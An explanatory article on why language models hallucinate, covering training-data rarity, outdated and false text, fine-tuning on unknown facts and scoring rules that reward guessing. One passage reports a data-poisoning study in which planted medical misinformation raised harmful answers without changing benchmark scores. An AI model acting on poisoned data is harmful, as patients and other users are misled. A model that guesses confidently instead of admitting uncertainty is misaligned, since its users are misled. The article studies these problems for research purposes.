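# Training-data, fine-tuning and decoding causes of hallucination in language models

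## How models acquire facts, and errors that come from training data

A language model answers a question by continuing the text one piece at a time, and the answer tends to read equally well whether it is true or false. Researchers call an answer a hallucination when it is false, or when it has no basis in the training text or the user's prompt. The cause can be the training text, the examples developers later use to fine-tune the model, or the procedure that generates the answer, and each cause needs a different remedy.

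*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which uses "hallucination" more narrowly to mean plausible falsehoods, gives a small example. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of their first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and requested a date only if the model knew it. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn. The training text may never have given the date. Later training may have taught the model to answer every birthday question with a date, or the right date may have been among the likely answers but not selected in random sampling.

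### The stages

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The name DEEPSEEK, for example, breaks into D, EEP, SEE and K.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers adjust the model's parameters so that it predicts the next token in a huge body of text. This procedure doesn't mark which sentences are true, and a fact gets into the parameters only because it helps to predict text. The result is a base model, which developers train further in supervised fine-tuning, using example prompts paired with the answers they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

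Decoding happens when the model is used. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the decoding procedure picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is.

### Rare facts

Each training document that states a fact shifts the model's parameters slightly in the same direction, so a fact repeated in thousands of documents changes them far more than one that appears in a single obituary.

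Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how models' accuracy on trivia questions varies with the number of training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. They used models whose training text is public, and the models answered from their parameters alone, without documents or search. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to above 55% on questions with about ten thousand.

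Human annotators, who could read the relevant page, did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, while models did worst on them, so rare questions don't seem to be inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time after deleting the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell significantly on the questions that had lost many documents, which is strong evidence that the deletions caused the drop. The document counts are rough. Of 300 documents checked by hand, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant, but errors in the counts would more likely weaken the trend than create it.

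Later models show the same dependence. Companies now rarely disclose their training text, so Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, used a scientific paper's citation count as a proxy for how often the paper appears in that text, after checking that the two rise together in two open corpora. They asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who wrote each of 9,108 papers. They calculated the error rate as (H + U) / (M + H + U), where M is the number of correct names, H the number invented and U the number missing. For papers with at most two citations, the rate exceeded 98% in all three models. For the most cited papers, it was about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. After controls for field, year, title length and number of authors, the odds of an error fell by about a third with each doubling of citations.

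The 98% figure overstates what a chat assistant would assert, because the prompt demanded a list of names and gave the model no way to decline. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) also ruled out "I don't know" answers when it tested GPT-4.1 on computer science papers. It found something like a threshold at roughly 1,000 citations, above which the model reproduced references almost word for word.

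### The share of facts seen once

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on this kind of error for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. For example, a model can't work out Kalai's birthday from other people's birthdays, however many it has learned.

Suppose the training text contains N statements of birthdays, all true and all in one format. Count the people whose birthday appears exactly once and divide by N. The result is the singleton rate, sr. If the text gives Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times and those of two obscure clerks once each, then N is 10 and sr is 2/10, or 20%. The theorem states that, with probability of at least 99%, a base model's error rate on birthday questions satisfies

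err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the number of wrong answers for each question, 364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. For the answers that the model gives a probability above 1/E, δ is the gap between their total probability under the model and their actual share of the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large gap could lower its training loss just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

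Ten statements are far too few for the bound to be informative. With 100 million statements, a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, so the model errs on at least 18% of birthday questions. With one million statements, the third term rises to 0.118 and the lower bound falls to about 8%. The popular version of the result, that 20% of facts seen once means at least 20% hallucinations, is approximately true when N is large.

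The bound on hallucination rests on an estimator devised by Alan Turing. In a sample, the share of observations that occurred only once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text concern people who appear once, then about a fifth of the birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays the text never gave. For those people, a calibrated model can only spread its probability over the calendar, and a date picked that way is wrong 364 times in 365. The bound holds even for a model that has memorised every fact it saw once, because those facts are only used to estimate how often questions will concern facts it never saw.

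Two of the conditions favor the model, since false statements in the text, or several ways of writing a date, would probably add errors. Another is that questions arrive in the same proportions as in the training text. The calibration condition limits the result most. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could make a model more like this program, although Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks which give no credit for "I don't know" have the opposite effect. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites supporting simulations by Miao and Kearns, in which changing the share of novel facts in the training set changed the hallucination rate as the theory predicts.

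### False text

Pretraining fits a model to its text whether the text is true or false, so the model learns a myth repeated on thousands of web pages the same way it learns a well-attested fact. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, made this problem widely known. Kalai and colleagues cite it as part of the evidence that models replicate errors in their training text, and add that later training reduces some of these errors, including conspiracy theories.

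In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues measured the effect of medical misinformation that made up 0.001% of the training text. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

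False text that makes up one part in 100,000 of a web corpus can be a much larger share of the text on a single medical topic, and the share within the topic is probably what affects a model's answers. The increase is modest and comes from text that the experimenters planted, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary web errors appear in answers. The flat benchmark scores are more useful for tracing a false answer, because they show that a model can score well on general tests even when its training text on a narrow subject contains errors.

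### Outdated text

A model can repeat a statement that was true when it was written but has since become false. Developers therefore publish a knowledge cutoff, the date after which little or none of the training text was written. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed in *Dated Data* that a model's knowledge can be years older than this date suggests.

A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month whose article versions it predicts best. One study measured this for various models, using monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023. The RedPajama models had an effective cutoff of mid-2019, although their training text includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

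A model's effective cutoff can be earlier than its advertised one because its training text contains old copies of documents. Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a new crawl picks up many old versions of Wikipedia articles. Filters that should remove duplicates miss copies that differ in a few characters. As a result, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the RedPajama training text predated 2023. In another corpus, the Pile, a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia was deliberately included three times, and models trained on it had an effective cutoff of March 2020, as advertised. With a version of the corpus that lacked the extra copies, the effective cutoff was earlier. The effective cutoff therefore depends on the number of copies as well as their age.

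*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) used a different method that also works on closed models. It asked each model 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates at which answers suddenly got worse. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, the drop came in September 2023, ten months before the July 2024 cutoff that the paper attributes to OpenAI. When asked for its cutoff, the model gave September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4 had a mild drop in February 2023 and a steep one in December 2024, close to its declared cutoff of January 2025. Between the two drops, it declined to answer nearly half of the questions. For Grok-4, the measured and declared dates agreed.

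Measurements of the same model can also disagree. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a benchmark for financial uses, finds that Llama-3.3-70B's factual knowledge ends ten quarters before the vendor's stated cutoff, but finds no gap for GPT-5. Pęzik and colleagues put the end of the Llama model's knowledge much later, in October 2023. Both Llama estimates may be right for the facts they tested, since Cheng and colleagues define the effective cutoff separately for each source of text.

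A model can give an outdated answer even when its training data includes the newer fact. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested 67 models on the change, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. At least 20 met the paper's criterion for knowing about the reform, which was giving the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned it. Yet 14 of these 20 gave the new province alone for at most 11% of plain questions about old addresses. Starting the question with a post-reform date raised that figure to as much as 100%.

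Many of the questions named the old province, which can lead a model to repeat it. But models also mostly gave the old province for 80 addresses that named no province. With reasoning off, ten of twelve models gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers about these addresses, even though the system prompt stated today's date. With reasoning on and the date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. These last comparisons rest on single runs that Phan and Nguyen added after seeing their main results.

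### Facts that are stored but not recalled

The Vietnamese case already casts doubt on the idea that a wrong answer means a missing fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) set out to distinguish missing facts from those a model has encoded but cannot recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, drawing eight answers to each question. A fact counts as encoded if the model usually supplies it when shown the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. It counts as known if the model usually answers all four plain questions about it correctly, including two that are reversed. For example, the reverse of "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" is "Where did Oasis play its first gig?"

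Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without a reasoning step before the answer, they failed to recall 26–34%. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from popular pages and 94.5% of facts from unpopular ones, but it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. When reasoning-trained models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the encoded facts that they had failed to recall without reasoning.

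This means that some of what looked like ignorance in the earlier results on rarity is a failure of retrieval in large models. Zhong and colleagues found signs of the same thing. When they gave GPT-4o four author lists to choose from, its accuracy on papers with at most two citations was 79% after correction for chance, compared with close to zero when it had to recall the names without a list. Picking from a list is easier, though, and a model might do it partly by matching names to a subject. Accuracy fell when the wrong lists contained a real collaborator of the first author, but it stayed far above chance. Wikipedia is also a favorable test, so the finding that models encode nearly all of its facts is little evidence that they encode private birthdays or obscure local records.

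A model can also replace a fact it could easily recall with a more common association. *PretrainRL* (2026) illustrates this with a corpus in which "Brand A shoes are red" appears a thousand times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue". A model trained on this corpus may learn that shoes are red, whatever the brand.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, state the idea as a theorem and test it. In their model, a prompt activates two competing associations, one that the prompt supports and a more common shortcut. The odds of the shortcut answer are then at least roughly the ratio of the shortcut's frequency in pretraining to the other association's, multiplied by the ratio of how strongly each implies its answer. The theorem assumes that the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between the two answers. This is close to assuming the failure,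 and they present it as one regime among others, so the tests are stronger evidence than the theorem.

One test describes a scientist in terms that fit two people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. For example, a physicist who did not formulate special relativity cannot be Einstein, even though the words "special relativity" are associated with him. Over 2,925 such questions, eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose wrongly between 2.5% and 37% of the time, in many cases after correctly answering separate questions about the relevant facts. A second test uses everyday choices, like whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. People usually walk short distances, but the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. Error rates on 500 of these questions ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Outsiders cannot count how often the competing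 associations occur in most of these models' training text, so the idea that frequency causes these errors is an inference. There is much better evidence that the needed facts were available to the models.

### Testing for a data cause

The most direct test is to ask the base model the question many times, in several wordings, with some randomness in the decoding. A base model has only been pretrained, so its errors cannot come from fine-tuning. It continues text and does not reliably follow instructions, so a few solved examples should precede the question (Kandpal and colleagues used four). SliCK, which Gekhman and colleagues built for their fine-tuning experiments, sorts facts by similar repeated questioning.

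If a model gives different wrong answers when asked the same question repeatedly, the fact was probably rare or absent in its training data. A web search, a citation count or a search of an open training corpus can give a rough estimate of how rare the fact is. If the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, the cause may be false text, outdated text or a more common pattern in the training data. Searching the web for that answer, checking whether it was ever true and repeating the question with a date in it can help identify which. If the base model reliably answers correctly and the finished assistant does not, the training text is probably not the cause.

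Rewording a question may catch less on its own than expected. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical comparisons between phrasings and found no significant effect, but reversing the question did matter. The set of questions should therefore include a reversed version, a multiple-choice version and, if possible, the opening of a passage that states the fact. If the model fails the plain question but succeeds on any of these, this suggests that it has stored the fact but does not recall it. Most commercial models have no public base version, which leaves only the checks on date and rarity, along with repeated questions to the finished assistant, whose errors may have other sources.

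Kalai's birthday looks like a rare fact by these criteria, since few documents are likely to mention it and the model gave a new date on each attempt. Rarity explains why the dates were wrong, but not why the model gave a date at all when it had been asked to do so only if it knew the answer.

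## Schulman's 2023 argument about imitation training

A model may give a date it hasn't learned because its developers trained it to answer. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and led the team that developed ChatGPT, made this argument in a talk at the University of California, Berkeley, on 19 April 2023. Supervised fine-tuning is a form of behavior cloning, in which a model is trained to reproduce answers that someone else has demonstrated. Schulman argued that when the demonstrators know things the model hasn't learned, copying their answers teaches it to make things up.

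Leo Gao published an earlier version of the argument in a 2021 post. Yoav Goldberg published the fullest written version, *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), in the same month as the talk and added some points of his own.

### The argument

Schulman compared what a model learns in pretraining to a graph of connected facts, according to a report on the talk by the technology news site The Decoder. In this comparison, fine-tuning teaches the model a function that reads facts from the graph and turns them into an answer.

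Suppose the fine-tuning data includes the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". The model already has this fact from pretraining, so the example only teaches it to answer with what it has stored. Now suppose the data also includes a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, which was not in the pretraining text. The demonstrated answer, "Solo", is correct, but the example teaches the model to produce a film title when it has no stored fact to draw on.

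Goldberg points out that training on the second example can have two effects. The model may memorize that one answer, which is harmless but not very useful, because developers want behavior that carries over to new questions. Or it may learn a behavior that does carry over, which is to give a plausible answer when it doesn't know the right one.

For each example, supervised fine-tuning minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the demonstrated answer. If a model has no information about a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss is ln 365, or about 5.9. If it moves half of its probability to "I don't know", the probability of each date halves and the loss rises to about 6.6. As long as all the demonstrations contain a date, putting any probability on "I don't know" raises the loss.

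Training a model to answer "I don't know" causes the opposite error when the model has stored the fact, because it learns to withhold the answer. To avoid both errors, the people writing the examples would have to know which facts the model has stored, and they usually don't.

If a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and the demonstrators answer all 100, a model that imitates them perfectly never abstains. It answers the 60 it knows and guesses the other 40. If one guess in ten is right, it gets 64 right and 36 wrong. Honest demonstrators don't solve the problem. If they know 80 of the 100, and what they know is unrelated to what the model knows, they will write "I don't know" for about 12 questions that the model could have answered and answer about 32 that it couldn't.

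The argument covers only questions that a model must answer from stored knowledge. Goldberg excludes creative writing and tasks based on a supplied text, such as summarization. In summarization, the facts are in the prompt, so the demonstrator and the model have the same information.

### Changing the answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) tested this mechanism directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They used the open 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Before fine-tuning, they prompted the base model with a few solved examples and drew 12 answers to each question. They called a question unfamiliar if more than six answers were wrong.

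They then fine-tuned the model on three versions of the same data:

- every question has its correct answer
- familiar questions have their correct answers, and unfamiliar ones have "I don't know"
- the same number of "I don't know" answers as in the second version, but on randomly chosen questions

The first two models answered most familiar new questions correctly. As the questions became less familiar, the first model gave more wrong answers, while the second more often answered "I don't know". The third model's answers did not vary with familiarity, although its training data contained just as many abstentions as the second's. The effect of abstentions therefore depends on which training questions they answer. The third model's randomly assigned abstentions resemble those of human demonstrators whose gaps in knowledge are unrelated to the model's.

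A second experiment used MMLU, a multiple-choice test with options A to D. A question counted as unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%. In one version of the training data, the correct letters were evenly spread, while in the other, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. After training on the second version, the model's predictions on new unfamiliar questions moved toward 50% B and 50% C, whichever letter was correct.

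Kang and colleagues explain both results with what they call an intelligent "blind guess". This is the single distribution of answers that, when used for every question, gives the lowest total loss over the unfamiliar examples. In supervised fine-tuning, it is how often each answer appears in those examples. A model that can't work out the right answer can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like, and it relies on this when a new question is unfamiliar.

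This is good evidence for Schulman's mechanism, because only the answers differed between the versions, and Mistral 7B behaved similarly. But both models are small by current standards, and the researchers fine-tuned each for a single task. They also note that many real questions are partly familiar, which their account does not cover.

The second TriviaQA model also shows that Goldberg went too far in concluding that truthful answers require reinforcement learning. His reason was that developers can't know what a model knows. For short factual questions, 12 samples from the base model gave a good enough estimate of what it knew, and supervised fine-tuning could then teach the model when to abstain. Long answers are harder. For a biography, for example, someone would have to write a version that leaves out only the details the model doesn't know.

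### Copying a stronger model

The demonstrator can also be another model. Developers often fine-tune a small model on the answers of a larger one, as Stanford researchers did with Alpaca. According to The Decoder, Schulman predicted that such models would learn to hallucinate more because they store fewer facts than the model they copy.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, much of it from conversations that users had shared online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the resulting answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But accuracy on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, fell from 17% to 10% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and from 20% to 15% for the 13-billion-parameter one. ChatGPT scored 31%. The share of outputs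 that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to at least 98%, the same as for ChatGPT.

Schulman's argument predicts fewer correct answers in a more confident tone, but that result has other possible explanations. Gudibande and colleagues think accuracy fell because the conversational style of the training data didn't suit the benchmark. Wrong answers and abstentions also receive the same score, so the score can't show whether the models guessed more.

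Narrower imitation raised accuracy instead. After fine-tuning on about 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the benchmark, the smaller LLaMA scored 22% and the larger one 27%. Copying a better-informed model can therefore improve accuracy, although these scores don't measure how the models handled questions they still couldn't answer.

### Penalizing wrong answers

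Schulman's remedy starts with behavior cloning, which can show a model how to express uncertainty, question a false premise or admit an error. Reinforcement learning then teaches it when to do so. This step scores the model's own answers, so the scores reflect what it can answer, and nobody has to list its knowledge in advance. Goldberg notes that the cloning step is needed because reinforcement learning can't reward "I don't know" if the model never produces it.

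Suppose a correct answer scores +1, a wrong answer −c and an abstention 0. A model that is right with probability p can expect p − c(1 − p) from answering. This is above zero only if

p > c/(1 + c)

The table applies this rule to the earlier example, in which the model has the knowledge to answer 60 of 100 questions and guesses on the rest, with a 10% chance of being right each time.

| Penalty c | Answering pays if confidence exceeds | Score for answering all 100 | Score for abstaining on the 40 unknown |
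|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 64 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 28 | 60 |
| 3 | 75% | −44 | 60 |

The first row is ordinary exam grading, where a blank and a wrong answer both score zero. Under such grading, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model's confidence. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a main reason hallucinations persist through later training. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may score an abstention below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Developers who tune their models to do well on these benchmarks are therefore likely to encourage guessing.

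Goldberg expected reinforcement learning to discourage made-up answers in the long run, because most of them would score badly. That only works if a wrong answer scores worse than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues propose writing the threshold into each benchmark question, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a model that should answer only when its confidence exceeds t. The penalty is 9 for a threshold of 90%. (For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

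Kang and colleagues also tested the effect of the scoring rule by giving +2 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one, and varying the score for abstaining. When abstaining scored −3, the same as a wrong answer, guessing could never lower the score. When it scored 0, answering had a higher expected score only above 60% confidence. On unfamiliar questions, models trained with −3 for abstaining increasingly guessed, while those trained with 0 increasingly abstained. Both had started from a model that already answered "I don't know" some of the time.

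The rule is harder to apply to long answers, which often mix true and false statements. The Decoder lists several difficulties that Schulman raised. OpenAI's human raters ranked answers, and a ranking shows which of two answers is better but not by how much. The raters often lacked the information to check a claim, and they tended to approve of "what's convincing, what sounds right".

Developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the scores. The reward model can have the same problem as the model it scores. If its training examples include true claims that it cannot verify, it learns to give high scores to unfamiliar claims in general. Kang and colleagues avoided this by building a reward model from Llama 2 7B and training it on answers sampled from Llama 2 7B itself. Unfamiliar claims in those answers were mostly false, so the reward model learned to give them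 low scores.

They compared it with a reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers, using biographies and plot summaries, with +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. Reinforcement learning with the stricter reward model produced fewer false facts than with the other reward model, and about as many true ones. It also produced fewer false facts than supervised fine-tuning alone, without reducing the number of true ones.

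### The InstructGPT objection

A commenter on Goldberg's note objects that OpenAI's own results contradict the argument. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on human demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, then applying reinforcement learning based on human rankings. The commenter cites a chart in which the model with supervised fine-tuning alone made things up less often than the model that also had reinforcement learning.

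The chart is a poor test of Schulman's argument because it covers only tasks where the answer should come from a supplied text, such as summarization. On these tasks, GPT-3 made up information in 41% of its outputs and InstructGPT in 21%. According to a reply under the note, the chart pools three model sizes, and supervised fine-tuning did better only at the largest.

TruthfulQA is somewhat more relevant to Schulman's argument, since its questions come without an accompanying text. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, 28% of the largest GPT-3's answers were true, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning and 71% for InstructGPT. Many of the supervised model's true answers were uninformative, however, so only 27% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 69% of InstructGPT's.

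The order changed when Ouyang and colleagues added an instruction to answer "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The supervised model then gave true answers 85% of the time and InstructGPT 61%. A variant trained without pretraining text mixed into its reinforcement learning reached 94%. These results don't support a simple claim that supervised fine-tuning makes a model guess and reinforcement learning stops it. They don't refute Schulman either, since TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions rather than facts the model doesn't know. The human rankings also weren't the kind of penalty he had in mind, because raters put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness during training.

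### Whether fine-tuning adds the fact

In other comments under the note, readers question whether fine-tuning leaves the stored facts unchanged. If training updates all of a model's parameters, the Han Solo example may simply add the film's title to those facts, which is what the developer wants.

A model could both store "Solo" and become more willing to invent titles for films it has no information about. The experiments by Kang and colleagues show that the second effect is real, but they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They are therefore weak evidence about fine-tuning that changes every parameter. Gekhman and colleagues' experiments with new facts, and the 2026 experiments on interference between facts, provide more direct evidence on this question.

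### The record of reinforcement learning

In an interview with Manke of UC Berkeley during the same visit, Schulman suggested that ChatGPT caught on partly because it "made less stuff up", but he gave no measurements. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning reduced some hallucinations, such as common misconceptions, but this evidence comes from the InstructGPT paper and a 2022 paper on feedback from AI, which both predate the talk. They also report that the latest models in September 2025 still hallucinated.

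Reinforcement learning may also make Schulman's threshold rule less reliable, because the rule only works if a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Schulman thought this was roughly true for simple questions, and the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Kalai and colleagues contrast such base models with models after reinforcement learning, whose confidence may no longer match their accuracy.

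Reinforcement learning has reduced some kinds of hallucination, but it does not prevent hallucination in general, and the scoring rule probably matters more than the choice of training method. Comparing successive commercial models wouldn't show how much reinforcement learning has helped, because developers tend to change the pretraining text, the demonstrations and the scoring at the same time.

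### Testing for learned guessing

Researchers can test whether fine-tuning taught a model to guess by asking it questions that nobody can answer, before and after fine-tuning. Questions about invented people, books and films work well, provided a search confirms that they don't exist. The test should also include questions that the base model usually gets right, because a model that abstains on everything would otherwise pass.

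Some of the solved examples in the base model's prompt should end in "I don't know", because the base model rarely abstains otherwise. The fine-tuned model should get the same prompt, since the examples affect how often a model abstains.

If the base model abstains on the invented questions and the fine-tuned model answers them, fine-tuning is the likely cause. If both answer, the base model already had the problem and fine-tuning failed to correct it. A fine-tuned model that abstains on questions the base model got right has learned to withhold correct answers. If it abstains equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions, the demonstrations probably contained "I don't know" answers that had little to do with which questions the model could answer correctly.

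Developers who control the fine-tuning data can also repeat Kang and colleagues' comparison by changing the answers to unfamiliar examples to "I don't know" and retraining. If the model then abstains where it previously answered falsely, the original demonstrations were at least part of the cause.

For a model without a public base version, only the second half of the test is possible. The birthday question has the same limitation because Kalai and colleagues asked it only of the finished DeepSeek-V3. The wrong dates therefore don't show whether fine-tuning taught the model to guess.

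## Fine-tuning on facts the model did not know

Fine-tuning a model on facts it did not know can teach it to guess, and can also make it give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured this loss of accuracy by varying the share of new facts in fine-tuning sets of a fixed size.

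### Sorting facts with SliCK

The researchers built a method called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge) to tell which facts a model had already stored. For each question, they assembled ten prompts, each beginning with four randomly chosen solved examples of the same kind of question. With each prompt, they collected one greedy answer, for which decoding always picks the most probable token, and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. The resulting 170 answers determine the question's category.

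| Category | Rule | Example | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers are correct | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Only sampled answers are ever correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
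| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The labels are approximate, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. In a check of 100 answers marked wrong, ten were paraphrases of the reference or differed from it only in how specific they were. But fine-tuned models got at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right, so the model probably had few of those facts.

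### Learning the new facts

The model was PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of Google's PaLM 2, before any fine-tuning. The questions were short and factual, and came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata. Each fine-tuning set had 6,142 questions of 12 kinds, such as where a person was born. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the fine-tuning questions, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. Training updated all the parameters and ran for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. By then the model had learned every example.

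The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. If training stopped there, the Unknown examples barely reduced accuracy, and deleting them beforehand made little difference. After 50 epochs, they reduced accuracy a lot. Models trained without them lost little accuracy from the extra epochs, even though they had fewer examples to learn from.

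Gekhman and colleagues summarized the pattern with a linear formula, fitted to test accuracy after each epoch:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of Known examples the model has learned so far, divided by the size of the fine-tuning set, and U is the same for Unknown examples. If all the examples are Known and the model has learned them all, K is 1 and U is 0, which gives 44.2%. If they are all Unknown and the model has learned them all, the result is 28.6%. The fit is good overall (R² = 0.86) but less accurate at the extremes.

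| Fine-tuning data | Formula | Measured after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| All known | 44.2% | 35.4% to 43.2%, depending on category |
| Half known, half Unknown | 36.4% | 38.8% |
| All Unknown | 28.6% | 25.8% |

Going from half Unknown examples to all Unknown examples lowered the score by 13 points, compared with about 8 in the formula. Known examples therefore seem to protect the model more than a straight line suggests.

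Among models fine-tuned only on known facts, those trained on MaybeKnown examples performed best. Models trained only on HighlyKnown facts reached 40.0% accuracy, mainly because they did worse on test questions that the original model got right only some of the time. A developer who filters the data should therefore remove the Unknown examples but keep more than the HighlyKnown ones.

When the fine-tuning data contained only Unknown examples, accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 epochs. On HighlyKnown test questions, which the model had answered correctly with every prompt before fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

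Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question that were absent from the fine-tuning data, by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the kinds that were present. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are located could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to produce answers without stored facts to support them, as Schulman argued.

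### Early stopping, filtering and relabeling

Early stopping and filtering both avoid most of the harm, but each has a drawback. Fine-tuning often covers many tasks, and the best stopping point may differ between them. Filtering requires sorting the examples first, which took more than 15 million model answers in this experiment. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 also kept their fine-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

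Another option is to change the answers to unfamiliar questions to "I don't know", as Kang and colleagues did. Gekhman and colleagues tried this on the half-known, half-Unknown data. At the best stopping point, the model trained on the original answers answered every test question and got 43.0% right. The model trained on the changed answers answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Relabeling therefore reduced wrong answers from 57% to about 22% of all questions, but it also reduced correct answers from 43% to about 36%. After 50 epochs of training, the first model's accuracy fell to 38.8%, while the second still got 61.8% of its answers right.

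These experiments used one model and short answers, so the size of the effect may differ for other models or longer answers. Gekhman and colleagues defined hallucination narrowly, as a wrong answer to a question whose answer the model knew before fine-tuning, and used test accuracy as a proxy for it. The proxy is reasonable because the models almost never got the Unknown test questions right. But test accuracy can't distinguish a fact the model has lost from one it fails to recall, or a guess from an abstention.

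### Guessing, capacity or interference

The damage might occur because the model learns a habit of guessing, because its capacity is limited and new facts displace old ones, or because new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations against each other in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*.

They first reproduced the damage in Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Half of the facts in the fine-tuning data were HighlyKnown and half were Unknown, and the test used other HighlyKnown facts. In the smallest model, test accuracy peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed near 96% when the data contained no new facts. The two larger models ended at about 85% with new facts and 95% to 97% without them.

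The researchers then invented up to a million places and assigned each one to a real country. In one version, they combined pieces of real place names, turning Bergamo and Pasadena into "Bergadena". In the other, they used random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the invented facts in both versions. At a million facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points. The random identifiers reduced it by 0 to 4 points, regardless of the number of facts.

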